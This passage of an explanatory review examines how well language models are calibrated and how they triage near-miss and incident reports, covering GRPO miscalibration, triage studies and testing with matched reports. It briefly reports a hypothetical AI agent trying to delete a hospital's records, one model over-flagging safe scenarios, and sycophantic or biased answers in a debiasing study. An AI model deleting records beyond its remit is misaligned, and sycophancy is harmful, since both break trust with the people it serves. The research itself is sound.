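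Unlike a quiz answer, an accident forecast concerns an outcome that depends partly on chance. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models on outcomes of this kind and found that a technical detail of training can ruin the models' calibration. In GRPO, a popular training method, the model makes several attempts at each question. Each attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

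To see what the division does, suppose an accident has a true chance of 20%, and the model's three attempts say 10%, 20% and 30%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. When no accident happens, the three rewards are close together, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the credit. When the accident does happen, the rewards are more than four times as spread out, so the division shrinks the lesson from the very cases that show 10% to be too low. Averaged over both outcomes, the credit is:

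| Stated chance | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.02 | +0.70 |
| 20% | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| 30% | −0.00 | −0.78 |

The model earns the most reward for reporting the true figure if the division is removed, but with the division it learns to report 10%, and the next round pushes its answer lower still. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, standard GRPO drove every probability below 50% down to 1%, the lowest available, and every one above 50% up to 99%. When they trained a Qwen model to predict the results of real gene experiments, its ECE was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 or less without the division or with either of two other methods. A developer could therefore use a proper scoring rule, train on real accident records, and still end up with a model that reports a 20% risk as 1%.

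Newer work has found further limits. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model trained this way learns only from the confidence values it already produces. If it never says 0.1%, it never learns that 0.1% would have earned a higher reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence clusters on a few values even after training for calibration, and proposes training the confidence estimate directly instead of as text. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier penalty but also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

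### How well calibrated recent models are

Recent models vary widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always claimed 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Some of this variation reflects how much the models knew, since the Brier score also depends on accuracy.

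Michael and colleagues tested 11 somewhat older models and found average confidence of 88% but accuracy of 79%. One of their tests comes closer to risk assessment, because they could calculate the true probabilities from official life tables. Given a person's sex and current age, a model had to guess the age at which the person would die and estimate the chance that the guess was correct to within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, the models' estimates averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, the estimates averaged 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%.

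People make the same error, which may arise because estimates that follow the difficulty of a question only loosely stay too close to the middle. For accidents, this would mean overstating small risks, whereas the GRPO result would mean understating them. The reasoning models did much better on the life-table questions, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the conversational models.

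Models do less well at forecasting real events. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked models about 3,000 questions from a prediction market, without letting them look anything up. On the more recent questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. These are only modestly better than the score of about 0.216 from giving every question the same probability, the overall share of "yes" outcomes. Newer versions did no better than older ones. According to the dates in the paper, three of the four models had training data from after the first of these more recent questions had been settled, so memory may have helped them a little.

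Models are often better at ranking risks than at estimating their probabilities. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had four older models predict individual outcomes in 31 datasets, in fields such as medicine, finance and transport. GPT-4o mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 but a median ECE of 0.24, and in many datasets the models' estimates were consistently too high or consistently too low. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a much newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its estimates for the 87 it then attempted had an AUROC of 0.714, so it could also rank its own chances. A good ranking may be enough to decide which report to read first, but deciding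 whether to close an airspace also requires an accurate probability.

### Why calibration doesn't rule out a closeness effect

Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of recurrence to each of 1,000 near misses and 1,000 plainly reported faults. Over the next year, 5% of the near misses and 15% of the faults recur. Overall, 10% recur, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though the estimates were too high for the near misses and too low for the faults. Alarming language in the near-miss reports may have doubled their estimates. The Brier score is 0.09, and correct estimates for both groups would lower it only to 0.0875.

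Errors do cancel like this in practice. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examines a program that predicts whether a small Qwen model's answers are right. On computer-security questions where the program was 70–80% confident, its average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. Among these answers, the program was about equally confident whether or not the model's reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, but only 50.0% were right when it had, compared with 90.6% when it had not.

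The usual remedy is multicalibration, which requires estimates to be calibrated within each chosen group as well as overall. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) argues for it because a model may be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. A safety office could catch the error in the example by making near misses one of the groups.

Even that wouldn't rule out a closeness effect. Suppose investigators use alarming language mostly for the closer passes, and incidents with alarming reports recur 15% of the time, compared with 5% for those with calm reports. A model could ignore the measured distance, match those rates using tone alone, and be perfectly calibrated in both groups. But adding one alarming sentence to a calm report would triple its estimate. Comparing calm and alarming versions of the same report can reveal this, while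 records of what happened can't, because tone and distance go together in them.

### Rare accidents

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how well language models are calibrated on rare accidents. When Ren and colleagues created extra prediction tasks from their datasets, they left out features with the same value in more than 99% of records. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses panels of models to estimate risks, and tested this method on the success rates of AI agents in cybersecurity tests. The estimates were close, with ECEs of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, but the panels could see how the other agents had done. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a scoring rule for probabilities as small as one in a billion, but the events it studies are harmful outputs from a language model.

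The usual measures of calibration are almost useless for probabilities this small. If one report in 1,000 leads to an accident, a model that always estimates zero risk has an ECE of 0.001 and a Brier score of 0.001, both of which look excellent. A model that always estimates 1%, ten times the true figure, has a Brier score of 0.00108. With bins ten points wide, every estimate from 0% to 10% goes into the same bin, so a model's estimates of 0.01% and 9% can average out to something reasonable. Training has the same problem, because a Brier penalty is barely larger for an estimate of 1% than for one of 0.1%.

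A better scoring rule wouldn't make up for having too few accidents in the data. If 1,000 reports lead to no accidents, that is consistent with a true rate of 0.1%, but a rate of 0.3% would still produce the same result one time in 20. Even 16,000 reports with 16 accidents would only narrow the rate to between about 0.06% and 0.16%. To check near misses separately, a safety office would need that many reports of near misses alone.

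Weather forecasters struggle with extremes even though they have far more data than the invented airspace provides. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) found that leading models of British wind speeds were miscalibrated for extreme winds, and that changing the training to correct this made forecasts of ordinary winds less well calibrated. The airspace has only 40 close passes and no collisions. That record would be 96% likely if each close pass had a 0.1% chance of becoming a collision, and still 13% likely if the chance were 5%, so ten years of reports would not show that a model stating either figure was wrong.

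## Language models in incident triage and analysis

Accidents are usually too rare to check a triage model against, so developers mostly train and test these models on severity ratings and other labels from human experts. A triage system extracts the facts from a free-text report, assigns a category and a severity, and ranks the report against others. A person then decides what to do. A closeness effect could enter at any of these steps. None of the tests below measured one directly, but they show a good deal about how these systems treat near misses in general.

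### Extracting the facts

SafeMTS is an American programme in which shipping companies confidentially share reports of near misses. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SafeMTS Report* (2025) used language models to analyse 19,161 reports from eight companies. The models supplied at least one causal factor for nearly all the reported events, whereas human reviewers had identified separate causal factors for only about 2% of them.

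Experts labelled 200 of the reports to check whether the models had filled in the fields correctly. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics describes the models' accuracy as high. But in one set-up it tried, Llama 3.2 received only the narrative and matched the experts on at least one causal factor just 46% to 53% of the time.

SafeMTS also has a field for an event's potential consequence, and a report's wording could strongly affect what a model enters there. The alarming version of the invented aircraft report ends with "would have hit the first", which names the consequence, while the calm version leaves readers to infer it. A model that only copies from the text could enter "collision" for the alarming version and leave the field blank for the calm one. If later steps use the extracted fields instead of the full report, they can't correct the mistake, and the calm report will get too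 low a priority.

Extraction can also present a vulnerable near miss as a resilient one. In *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Matthews (2025) ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 254,126 reports that pilots, controllers and others had sent to NASA, including 11,677 reports of near midair collisions. Matthews prompted the model to quote any "resilient behavior", meaning actions that kept a situation safe, and to sort the quotes into anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning.

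Safety staff can learn from what people did right, which was the purpose of the project. But a later step that used only these quotes would include a crew following an alarm and levelling off, and might leave out that the alarm had come late. The correct output for the invented incident would be an empty list, which the prompt allowed, since neither crew saw the other aircraft and nobody acted to prevent a collision. However, the model may not have sorted its quotes reliably. It found 146,517 examples of responding and only 244 of anticipating, although one of the prompt's own examples of anticipating was carrying extra fuel because of thunderstorms, which is not unusual. People tend to report things they didn't anticipate, but that seems unlikely to explain a ratio of 600 to one.

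### Categories that don't fit near misses

*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes programs that sort road videos into crashes, near misses and everything else. In one scheme, a crash probability above 0.5 means a crash, and one between 0.4 and 0.5 means a near miss. This treats uncertainty about whether a crash happened as a measure of how close one came to happening. A sharp recording of a car missing a cyclist by inches plainly shows no crash, so a good classifier might give it 0.05, and the program would not label it a near miss. Grainy footage of a real crash might get 0.45, and the program would label it a near miss.

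Other systems have no category for near misses. *ConstructCIE* (2026), a dataset of construction accidents, comes with a prompt for classifying severity as a fatality, a hospitalised injury or a non-hospitalised injury. These options are reasonable for accidents, but if a company used the prompt on a report of a steel beam landing a foot from a worker, the model would have to invent a minor injury or answer "None", which the prompt reserves for missing information.

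Training data can cause a similar problem. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, trained small classifiers on more than 100,000 American reports of severe injuries, and these reached 75% accuracy on held-out reports. They also designed a score for how informative a report is, which they hope will help people write better reports of accidents and near misses. For each of four fields (the event, its source, the type of injury and the body part), the score is

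1 − (entropy of the classifier's answer) / (highest possible entropy)

Each field's score equals 1 if the classifier puts all its probability on one answer and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly. The report's overall score is the average across the four fields. A near miss has no injury and no injured body part, so two of the fields have no right answer. If the classifier is completely uncertain about those two and certain about the others, the report scores 0.5, even if it is well written. Smetana and colleagues call the score preliminary and found that it was distorted for fatal accidents, which differed from the training reports. Near misses differ from the training reports at least as much.

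Even with suitable categories, people and models can disagree about whether a near miss took place. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the radio calls, flight tracks, weather and chart for a real incident at Half Moon Bay, a California airport with no control tower. One aircraft turned towards the runway in front of another that was already on final approach. The second pilot warned over the radio that they might have to abandon the landing, and the first aircraft moved aside. Gemini correctly identified a right-of-way violation but wrote that the response to the warning had "prevented a potential near mid-air collision", whereas Darrell and colleagues write that the violation "led to a near mid-air collision". An office that counts near midair collisions would therefore include this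 incident if it used the researchers' description, but not if it used Gemini's.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Triage systems can err by rating too many reports as serious (over-triage) or too few (under-triage). Darrell and colleagues measured both errors with 94 invented scenarios, 63 dangerous and 31 safe. They gave six models only the radio calls and the weather. The table shows each model's results with the best of the six prompting set-ups tested.

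| Model | Dangerous scenarios missed | Safe scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.3% | 0.0% |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose each model's best set-up using the same scenarios. GPT-5.4's scores imply that it flagged 21 of the 31 safe scenarios when the prompt contained no worked examples. The prompt partly encouraged this by telling the models to answer "danger" if there was any conflict or gap in communication, yet three models given the same instruction raised no false alarms in their best set-ups. GPT-5.4 ranked the scenarios well, with an AUROC of 0.95, so its main problem was that its threshold for answering "danger" was too low.

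The scenarios may also have been easier than real incidents. In the dangerous scenario printed in the paper, a pilot announces "near midair on short final", so a model could get it right by recognising those words. A finer version of the test splits danger into "warning" and "hazard" according to how imminent a collision is. Those labels make sense for deciding whether to alert a pilot immediately, but a safety office that used them to estimate next year's risk would build the proximity heuristic into its system.

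The medical evidence doesn't point clearly to over-triage or under-triage. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared GPT-4o's ratings of chatbot replies with clinicians' ratings. It did not test triage of patients. In 1,350 pairs of ratings, GPT-4o underestimated the potential for harm 61 times and overestimated it 53 times. The overestimates were often extreme. In 46 of the 53, the clinician had rated the reply "best practice". Newer models still missed some dangerous replies. Of 106 replies that clinicians agreed had a high potential for harm, GPT-5.2 identified 90 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 82.

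*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compares doctors' hospital records for patients with acute poisoning with records produced using DeepSeek and GPT-5.1. Its examples of errors include a DeepSeek model overrating the severity of poisoning by one point. Omissions were more common, averaging 1.62 in the DeepSeek records and 1.45 in the GPT-5.1 records, compared with 0.68 in the doctors' own. An omission could lower the apparent danger if the missing fact was a failed alarm, or raise it if the missing fact was a safeguard that worked.

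### Actual and potential severity

Suppose a radiotherapy machine is set to deliver ten times the right dose, and a technician happens to notice the error just before treatment. The actual severity is zero, but the potential severity is extreme. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (Beidler, Nguyen et al., 2025) points out that hospitals' scales differ in how they weigh actual severity, possible severity and the likelihood that the harm would have happened. The same report can therefore get different scores in two hospitals, even if both apply their scales correctly.

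Researchers trained two programs on 7,094 reports from their own radiotherapy department, where a weekly panel had scored each report from 0 to 4 on a "near-miss risk index". One was BlueBERT, a small language model trained on medical text, and the other was a simpler program that relied on which words appeared. Both ranked new reports from the department fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 respectively. On an international collection of reports, they did little or no better than chance, at 0.56 and 0.42. BlueBERT improved to 0.78 after further training on reports from that collection.

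The collection's severity labels include "potential serious" and "potential major", so the programs may have failed partly because it defines severity differently. Differences in equipment and vocabulary may explain the rest. Either way, the programs had learned how one department rated its reports, and this didn't carry over to other hospitals. The scores combine near misses with harmful incidents, so we can't tell from them whether either program was worse on near misses.

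A hospital also has to choose how many reports to flag. When the retrained BlueBERT flagged 20% of the international test reports, it found 18 of the 39 serious ones and raised five false alarms. When it flagged 50%, it found 31 and raised 27 false alarms. If alarming wording got a few reports flagged, they would displace others that needed review.

### Ranking near misses below harm

In the largest of the hospital studies, the researchers chose to rank near misses low. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used 101,239 reports from a Canadian health system. A committee had sorted 2,675 of them into four groups: 1,037 events with substantial harm, 830 with little or no significant harm, 56 near misses, and 752 that raised no safety concern. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to rank reports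 in that order.

The model was good at finding serious harm. Among about 535 of the committee's reports that the researchers had set aside for testing, the 200 it ranked highest included 83% of the high-severity events. Ranking by the severity that staff had entered when they filed the reports found 41%, only slightly better than the roughly 37% expected from picking 200 at random. In a harder test with about 20,000 reports, including ones the committee had never seen, the model's top 200 included 77% of the high-severity events, compared with 21% for the staff ratings.

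However, this success is weak evidence about near misses. The order ranks a fatal dose that a nurse caught in time below an error that left a patient slightly bruised, and the main measures count any near miss in the top 200 as a mistake. This suits a hospital that must investigate serious harm quickly, but it ignores potential severity. The test set would also have contained only about 11 of the 56 near misses, too few for a reliable error rate.

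Fifty-six near misses is also surprisingly few, given that near misses are usually far more common than accidents. Most were probably among the 98,564 reports that specialists never sent to the committee. In the larger dataset, all of those reports count as raising no safety concern, so a model trained on it would learn to classify ordinary near misses the same way. Chen and colleagues warn that the model may partly reproduce the hospital's past decisions about which reports to send on, instead of recognising severity.

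Reports of AI failures raise the same problem. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the tracker uses language models to classify reports from a public database because there are too many for people to review carefully. It also lets users examine the severity of the harms. If an AI agent tried to delete a hospital's records and failed only because the network happened to be down, a scale of actual harm would put the incident at the bottom.

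### Who gets the blame

Some systems also analyse why an incident happened and who was responsible. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models*, Oguz (2025) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same 144 short accounts of a driver crashing into a tree. Oguz varied the driver's age and sex, the city, the cause (phone use, speeding or fatigue) and whether the driver was delivering food or driving privately. The driver died in half the accounts and suffered a spinal injury in the other half. The models suggested how to prevent such crashes, named who was mainly responsible, and then rated the responsibility of everyone from regulators to the driver.

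Injury severity made little difference overall. The purpose of the journey mattered far more. The models blamed the driver in all 144 private cases and the delivery company in 100 of the 144 work cases. Oguz criticises this as shifting blame according to context. But some of the shift was reasonable, because the delivery driver in the fatigue cases had fallen asleep "after working for 16 hours straight", which is evidence about the employer.

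The exception was DeepSeek's treatment of delivery drivers who had been looking at their phones. It mainly blamed the company in nine of 12 cases when the driver died, but in only one of 12 when the driver survived. (The thesis once gives the second figure as 25%, but its table and totals imply one in 12.) GPT-4o blamed the driver in 23 of 24 such cases, whatever the outcome.

Oguz calls DeepSeek's shift outcome bias. Taken alone, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time, but Oguz found it with a method that searches many subgroups for differences, so the result needs to be replicated. The outcome also happened to the person DeepSeek was judging, so the model may have been reluctant to blame someone who had died. That reluctance wouldn't apply to the controller in the invented incident, who would be alive either way. Both outcomes were severe injuries or worse,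 so the experiment can't show how the models would have judged a driver who missed the tree.

The form of the question had a larger effect. Nearly 90% of the models' suggestions for prevention targeted something other than the driver's behaviour, yet the same models held the driver mainly responsible in 65% of cases. An incident form with the question "Who was responsible?" may therefore produce a very different analysis from one with the question "What would have prevented this?" Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, asked four models for the root causes, lessons and suggested actions in 19 radiotherapy incidents. That request is sensible when something went wrong in the work itself, but after a sound decision that turned out badly by chance, it could produce the kind of misleading lesson that Nakayashiki found.

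### When a person asks a model for advice

At the last step, a person decides what to do, and a model could improve that decision even if the model has biases of its own. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, reports an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Participants imagined driving a taxi passenger to the airport. A very accurate app said that 11% of drivers arrived late by one route and 15% by the other, and the participants took the better route. Half then read that the passenger caught the flight, and the other half read that a truck held them up and the passenger missed it. Everyone then chose a route for the next trip.

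One late arrival should hardly change an accurate figure of 11%, so the outcome shouldn't have affected the choice. But among people without a model, the share choosing the worse route was 32 percentage points higher after the missed flight. Among people who had to send Gemini 2.5 Flash at least one message before answering, the gap was 10 points.

Only 70% of the people who had to consult the model finished the study, compared with 94% of those without one, and the people who stayed may have been more careful. But drop-out probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. If the 70% who finished had a gap of 10 points, the 30% who dropped out would have needed a gap of about 83 points to bring the whole group up to 32. Extra time to think doesn't explain the improvement well either. Another group spent just as long with a version of the model that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers,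 and showed significantly more outcome bias than the group that got direct advice.

The taxi problem was easy for the model because the question stated both rates, which most incident reports don't, and comparing them gave the right answer. The model also made one bias worse, the decoy effect. When people chose between magazine subscriptions, it identified the inferior option as a decoy but still recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote. BIT also tested people on two of the other biases after taking the model away and found no significant difference between the groups, so those who had used the model had probably not learned to avoid those biases. For a safety officer reading the alarming aircraft report, the benefit would depend on whether the model used the base rate or was swayed by the last sentence.

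### Biased labels and shared errors

A model that learns from human severity ratings also learns the raters' mistakes. Suppose 100 near-miss reports use alarming language and 100 use calm language, and half of each group describe serious danger. Reviewers rate 70 of the alarming reports as serious, including 20 that aren't. They rate only 30 of the calm reports as serious and miss the other 20 that are. Scored against these ratings, a model that judged all 200 reports correctly would get 80%, while a model that copied the reviewers' mistakes would get 100%. Training on these labels would therefore push the model towards the reviewers' closeness effect, and a test that used the same labels wouldn't detect it.

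Real labels are unreliable enough for this to matter. Beidler and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 28 radiotherapy department staff rated the severity of incidents. Their agreement was 0.376, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and their ratings varied with their profession and with whether they attended quality meetings. Labels can also miss harm that the text describes. For *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, researchers reread incident reports and reclassified those that described harm to patients or families.

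Once a hospital uses a model to triage incident reports, the model's choices can become training labels for the next model. If the first model passes over a calmly written report of a near miss, no committee reviews it, and the hospital's records may treat the near miss as harmless. A new model trained on those records would then learn to pass over similar reports.

Replacing many human readers with one model also changes how errors add up. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 4, people rate alarming near misses 0.2 points too high on average, and their individual ratings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. A model rates the same reports 0.5 points too high, but its ratings vary by only 0.1. If the variations are independent, the average of n ratings has an expected squared error of

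b² + s²/n

where b is the shared bias and s is the standard deviation. One person's error is 1.04 and the model's is 0.26, so the model is better than a single reader. But the average of ten people has an error of 0.14, while running the model ten times only reduces its error from 0.26 to 0.25. The people's individual mistakes mostly cancel, and the model's bias remains.

How much this matters depends on how much of their error human readers share. Outcome bias won't average out across readers if most of them have it, and many offices have only one person read each report. No published triage study appears to have separated a model's shared bias from its random variation, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative.

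If a model gave higher risk ratings to incidents that sounded close to disaster, those reports would move ahead of equally dangerous ones with calmer wording. The same thing would happen in every office that used the model. An error that affects all reports equally can be easier to correct. If a model rates every report one point too high, the ranking stays the same, and the office can subtract the point.

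## How to test a triage model and reduce the bias

A safety office can test its triage model for a closeness effect without waiting for accidents, because the test compares the model's answers with each other rather than with actual outcomes. The office can then repeat the test to see whether a remedy works or just stops the model from responding to evidence.

### Matched reports

The tester writes several versions of each incident report and compares versions that differ in only one way. All of them give the same base rate and the same account of which barriers worked and which failed, such as the silent alarm in the invented aircraft report.

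| What changes | What the model estimates | Correct difference |
|---|---|---|
| The last sentence is calm, alarming or absent | Chance of a collision here next year | None |
| The same facts come with a resilient or a vulnerable description | Chance of a collision here next year | None |
| The aircraft miss or collide, and the report states the odds | Chance of a collision when the controller cleared the aircraft | None |
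| The aircraft pass at 450 or 80 feet, and the report explains what the distance reveals | Chance that the controllers' equipment is faulty | Large |

The version with no last sentence shows which ending biases the estimate. Suppose a model's estimate is 4% after the calm ending and 8% after the alarming one. If the estimate is 4% with neither ending, the alarming sentence raised it. If it is 8% with neither, the calm sentence wrongly lowered it.

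The third comparison has to include the odds, as Baron and Hershey did for the operation in their study. The ten-year record also has to end before the incident, because otherwise the version with a collision would contradict it.

The last row is a control. Without it, a model that gave the same answer to every report would get a perfect score. Suppose the report includes these figures. Among airports that have just had a pass closer than 500 feet, one in ten has a faulty spacing display. Where the display is faulty, 60% of such passes are closer than 100 feet, compared with 15% where it works. The chance of a fault is then about 5% after a pass at 450 feet and 31% after one at 80 feet. A model that gives the same figure for both is failing to use the distance as evidence.

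A reasoning model may solve that with arithmetic, so the tester should add controls that have no exact answer. One option is the lifting cable from earlier, with a breaking point of 5.1 tonnes in one version and 50 tonnes in the other. The chance of a future break should clearly be higher in the first version.

### Measuring the effect in log-odds

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The closeness effect is the log-odds after the alarming version minus the log-odds after the calm one. For a model that says 8% and 4%, it is

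ln(0.08/0.92) − ln(0.04/0.96) = −2.44 + 3.18 = 0.74

Since e^0.74 is about 2.1, the alarming sentence has roughly doubled the odds.

Either figure is defensible by itself, but giving both for the same facts is a mistake. The invented airspace has four close passes a year. Someone who started with the Beta(1,9) belief from the earlier example would now give each pass a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a collision, or about 8% a year. Someone who started with Beta(1,59) would say about 4%.

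Log-odds are a better measure here than percentage points. A rise from 50% to 54% is also four points, but few offices would act on it, and it is only 0.16 in log-odds. Log-odds also suit the control, because the same evidence should shift them by the same amount whatever the starting probability. In the example of the faulty display, the correct shift is 2.14, even if the model starts from a probability other than the stated one in ten.

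The measure can't use an estimate of 0%, which has no log-odds. It would also miss a doubling from 1% to 2%, because the models tend to answer in multiples of 5%. Asking for the risk as "one chance in how many" avoids both problems if the model gives finer-grained answers.

### Sessions, scenarios and people

The scope insensitivity test showed that each version needs a fresh session. The tester should also run each version several times to learn how much the answers vary when nothing changes.

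Repeating one report a thousand times measures the effect only for that report. If the effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 25 scenarios has a standard error of 0.1, and using 100 scenarios reduces it to 0.05. Writing good pairs takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues had two people check all 240 of their scenarios for any difference in severity or tone beyond the intended one, and they revised the pairs that failed.

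Effects in opposite directions can cancel out, so the tester should also report the average size of the effect, ignoring its sign, alongside the same figure for identical prompts.

Models' training data probably includes descriptions of the classic experiments. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote new versions of a classic problem and still couldn't test whether their exact scenarios were in a model's training data. Someone repeating Teigen's icicle study could use two cyclists and a falling branch instead. If the effect appears with the icicle and vanishes with the branch, it probably came from memorization of the study.

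*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) shows why the tester also needs people's answers to the same reports. The study used six simplified Polish criminal cases that 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, had already rated for guilt from 1 to 10. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, presented in either order. Some participants gave one rating at the end, and others also gave one halfway through. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did the same task in 720 independent sessions each. The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating part came last.

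| Who rated | Final rating only | Rating halfway as well |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

These are raw averages, and chance differences in the cases each group received may explain a little of the variation. All three gave too much weight to the evidence that came last. But the halfway rating affected people and GPT-4o differently. In people, it exaggerated the effect of the later evidence, which lowered the final rating when that evidence was exonerating. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating in both orders. A researcher without the human data might have called both of GPT-4o's effects human-like.

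The results also affect how to design a near-miss test. In the aircraft report, the calm or alarming sentence comes last, where it may have the most influence, so some versions should put it first. A question about severity could also change the answer to a later question about probability, so each question should be asked alone in some sessions.

### Probability and action

A model that recommends more inspections after an alarming report may have raised its estimate of the risk, or it may have become more cautious about the same risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone through wind, assigned patients to urgency levels, and divided money between safe and volatile assets. In each task, the models and people scored the danger from 0 to 100, and the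 researchers sorted the participants' decisions into five levels from most cautious to most aggressive.

For each model, Sun and colleagues fitted a curve giving the expected decision at every level of perceived danger. The curve's average height is the model's risk attitude. The curves can show, for example, that two models make different decisions about a patient whose danger they both score at 60.

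Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Leaving it out makes the models look more consistent than they are. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task was not significantly related to the order in the other tasks. The models' attitudes also covered a much narrower range than people's.

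For near misses, the method would distinguish two faults with different remedies. Suppose an office wants an inspection whenever the yearly risk exceeds 5%. One model estimates 4% after the calm report and 8% after the alarming one, and applies the rule correctly both times. Another estimates 4% both times but recommends an inspection only after the alarming report. The office could correct the second model's fault by applying the 5% rule itself, but this would not correct the first model's estimates.

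However, a danger score can include severity as well as probability, and the models in the drone task gave their scores when they already knew how the flight had gone. An office would do better to ask for the probability of a named event within a stated period.

The tone of the answer can also influence the reader. Zhang and colleagues had three people rate pairs of model responses without telling them which wording had produced each one. The raters judged that responses to the loss wording presented more risk (3.51 out of 5, compared with 3.24) and were more directive (3.55 compared with 3.23). The explanation could therefore alarm a safety officer even if the number beside it was sound.

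### Cases written before anyone knew the outcome

Real incidents make a more convincing test than invented ones, but an investigator's account can reveal an outcome that the tester meant to hide. In Zhu and colleagues' study of emergency patients, a simple program that read only the history from the discharge notes identified the right group of diagnoses 55.9% of the time. A similar program that read the patients' actual examination results was right 40.0% of the time, so what the doctors chose to write down apparently revealed more than the tests did.

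Filtering out the answer doesn't fix this. Zhu and colleagues had a model write case summaries and threw away the 34.6% that stated the diagnosis. Of the remaining summaries, 46.9% still contained a word from the diagnosis's name. Deleting such words didn't make the diagnosis easier to guess, but replacing them with a placeholder did, slightly, because the placeholder was itself a clue. A model might similarly infer from "[outcome removed]" in an incident report that something serious happened.

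They recommend building cases from what staff recorded when the patient arrived, or at least reporting a score on such cases alongside the main one. For aviation, that would mean using radio recordings, radar tracks and the first log entry instead of the investigation report. The choice matters less for comparing models. Six diagnostic agents all scored higher on the retrospective summaries, by 7.2 percentage points on average, but their ranking barely changed. An office that only wants to know which of several models is best may therefore get the right answer from cases written with hindsight, but it can't use them to learn how well a model would have judged the danger at the time.

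### Consulting a blinded copy

One remedy is to tell the model to ignore the outcome or the alarming language. In the hindsight experiment described earlier, current models told to ignore an outcome slightly overcorrected. Older models did much worse when told to ignore other kinds of information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, varying the person's race and gender. It also tested each decision with those details removed. The table shows the average gap, in log-odds, between a model's answer with the details and its answer without them.

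| What the prompt told the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Judge only a version with the details removed, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Answer as you would if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the models further from the answer they would have given in real ignorance. The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but they also changed how readily the models said yes to everyone, so a wider gap from that answer doesn't mean that the models discriminated more. These gaps may also overstate the practical effect, because models often give one-word answers with near certainty, and a shift from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the log-odds without changing any decision.

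Unlike a person, a model can send a question to a fresh copy of itself that has never seen the biasing detail, and Christian and Mazor's remedy relies on this. Both models mostly followed the blinded copy's answer when the researchers supplied it. Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no remedy, and showed no significant bias for or against any group.

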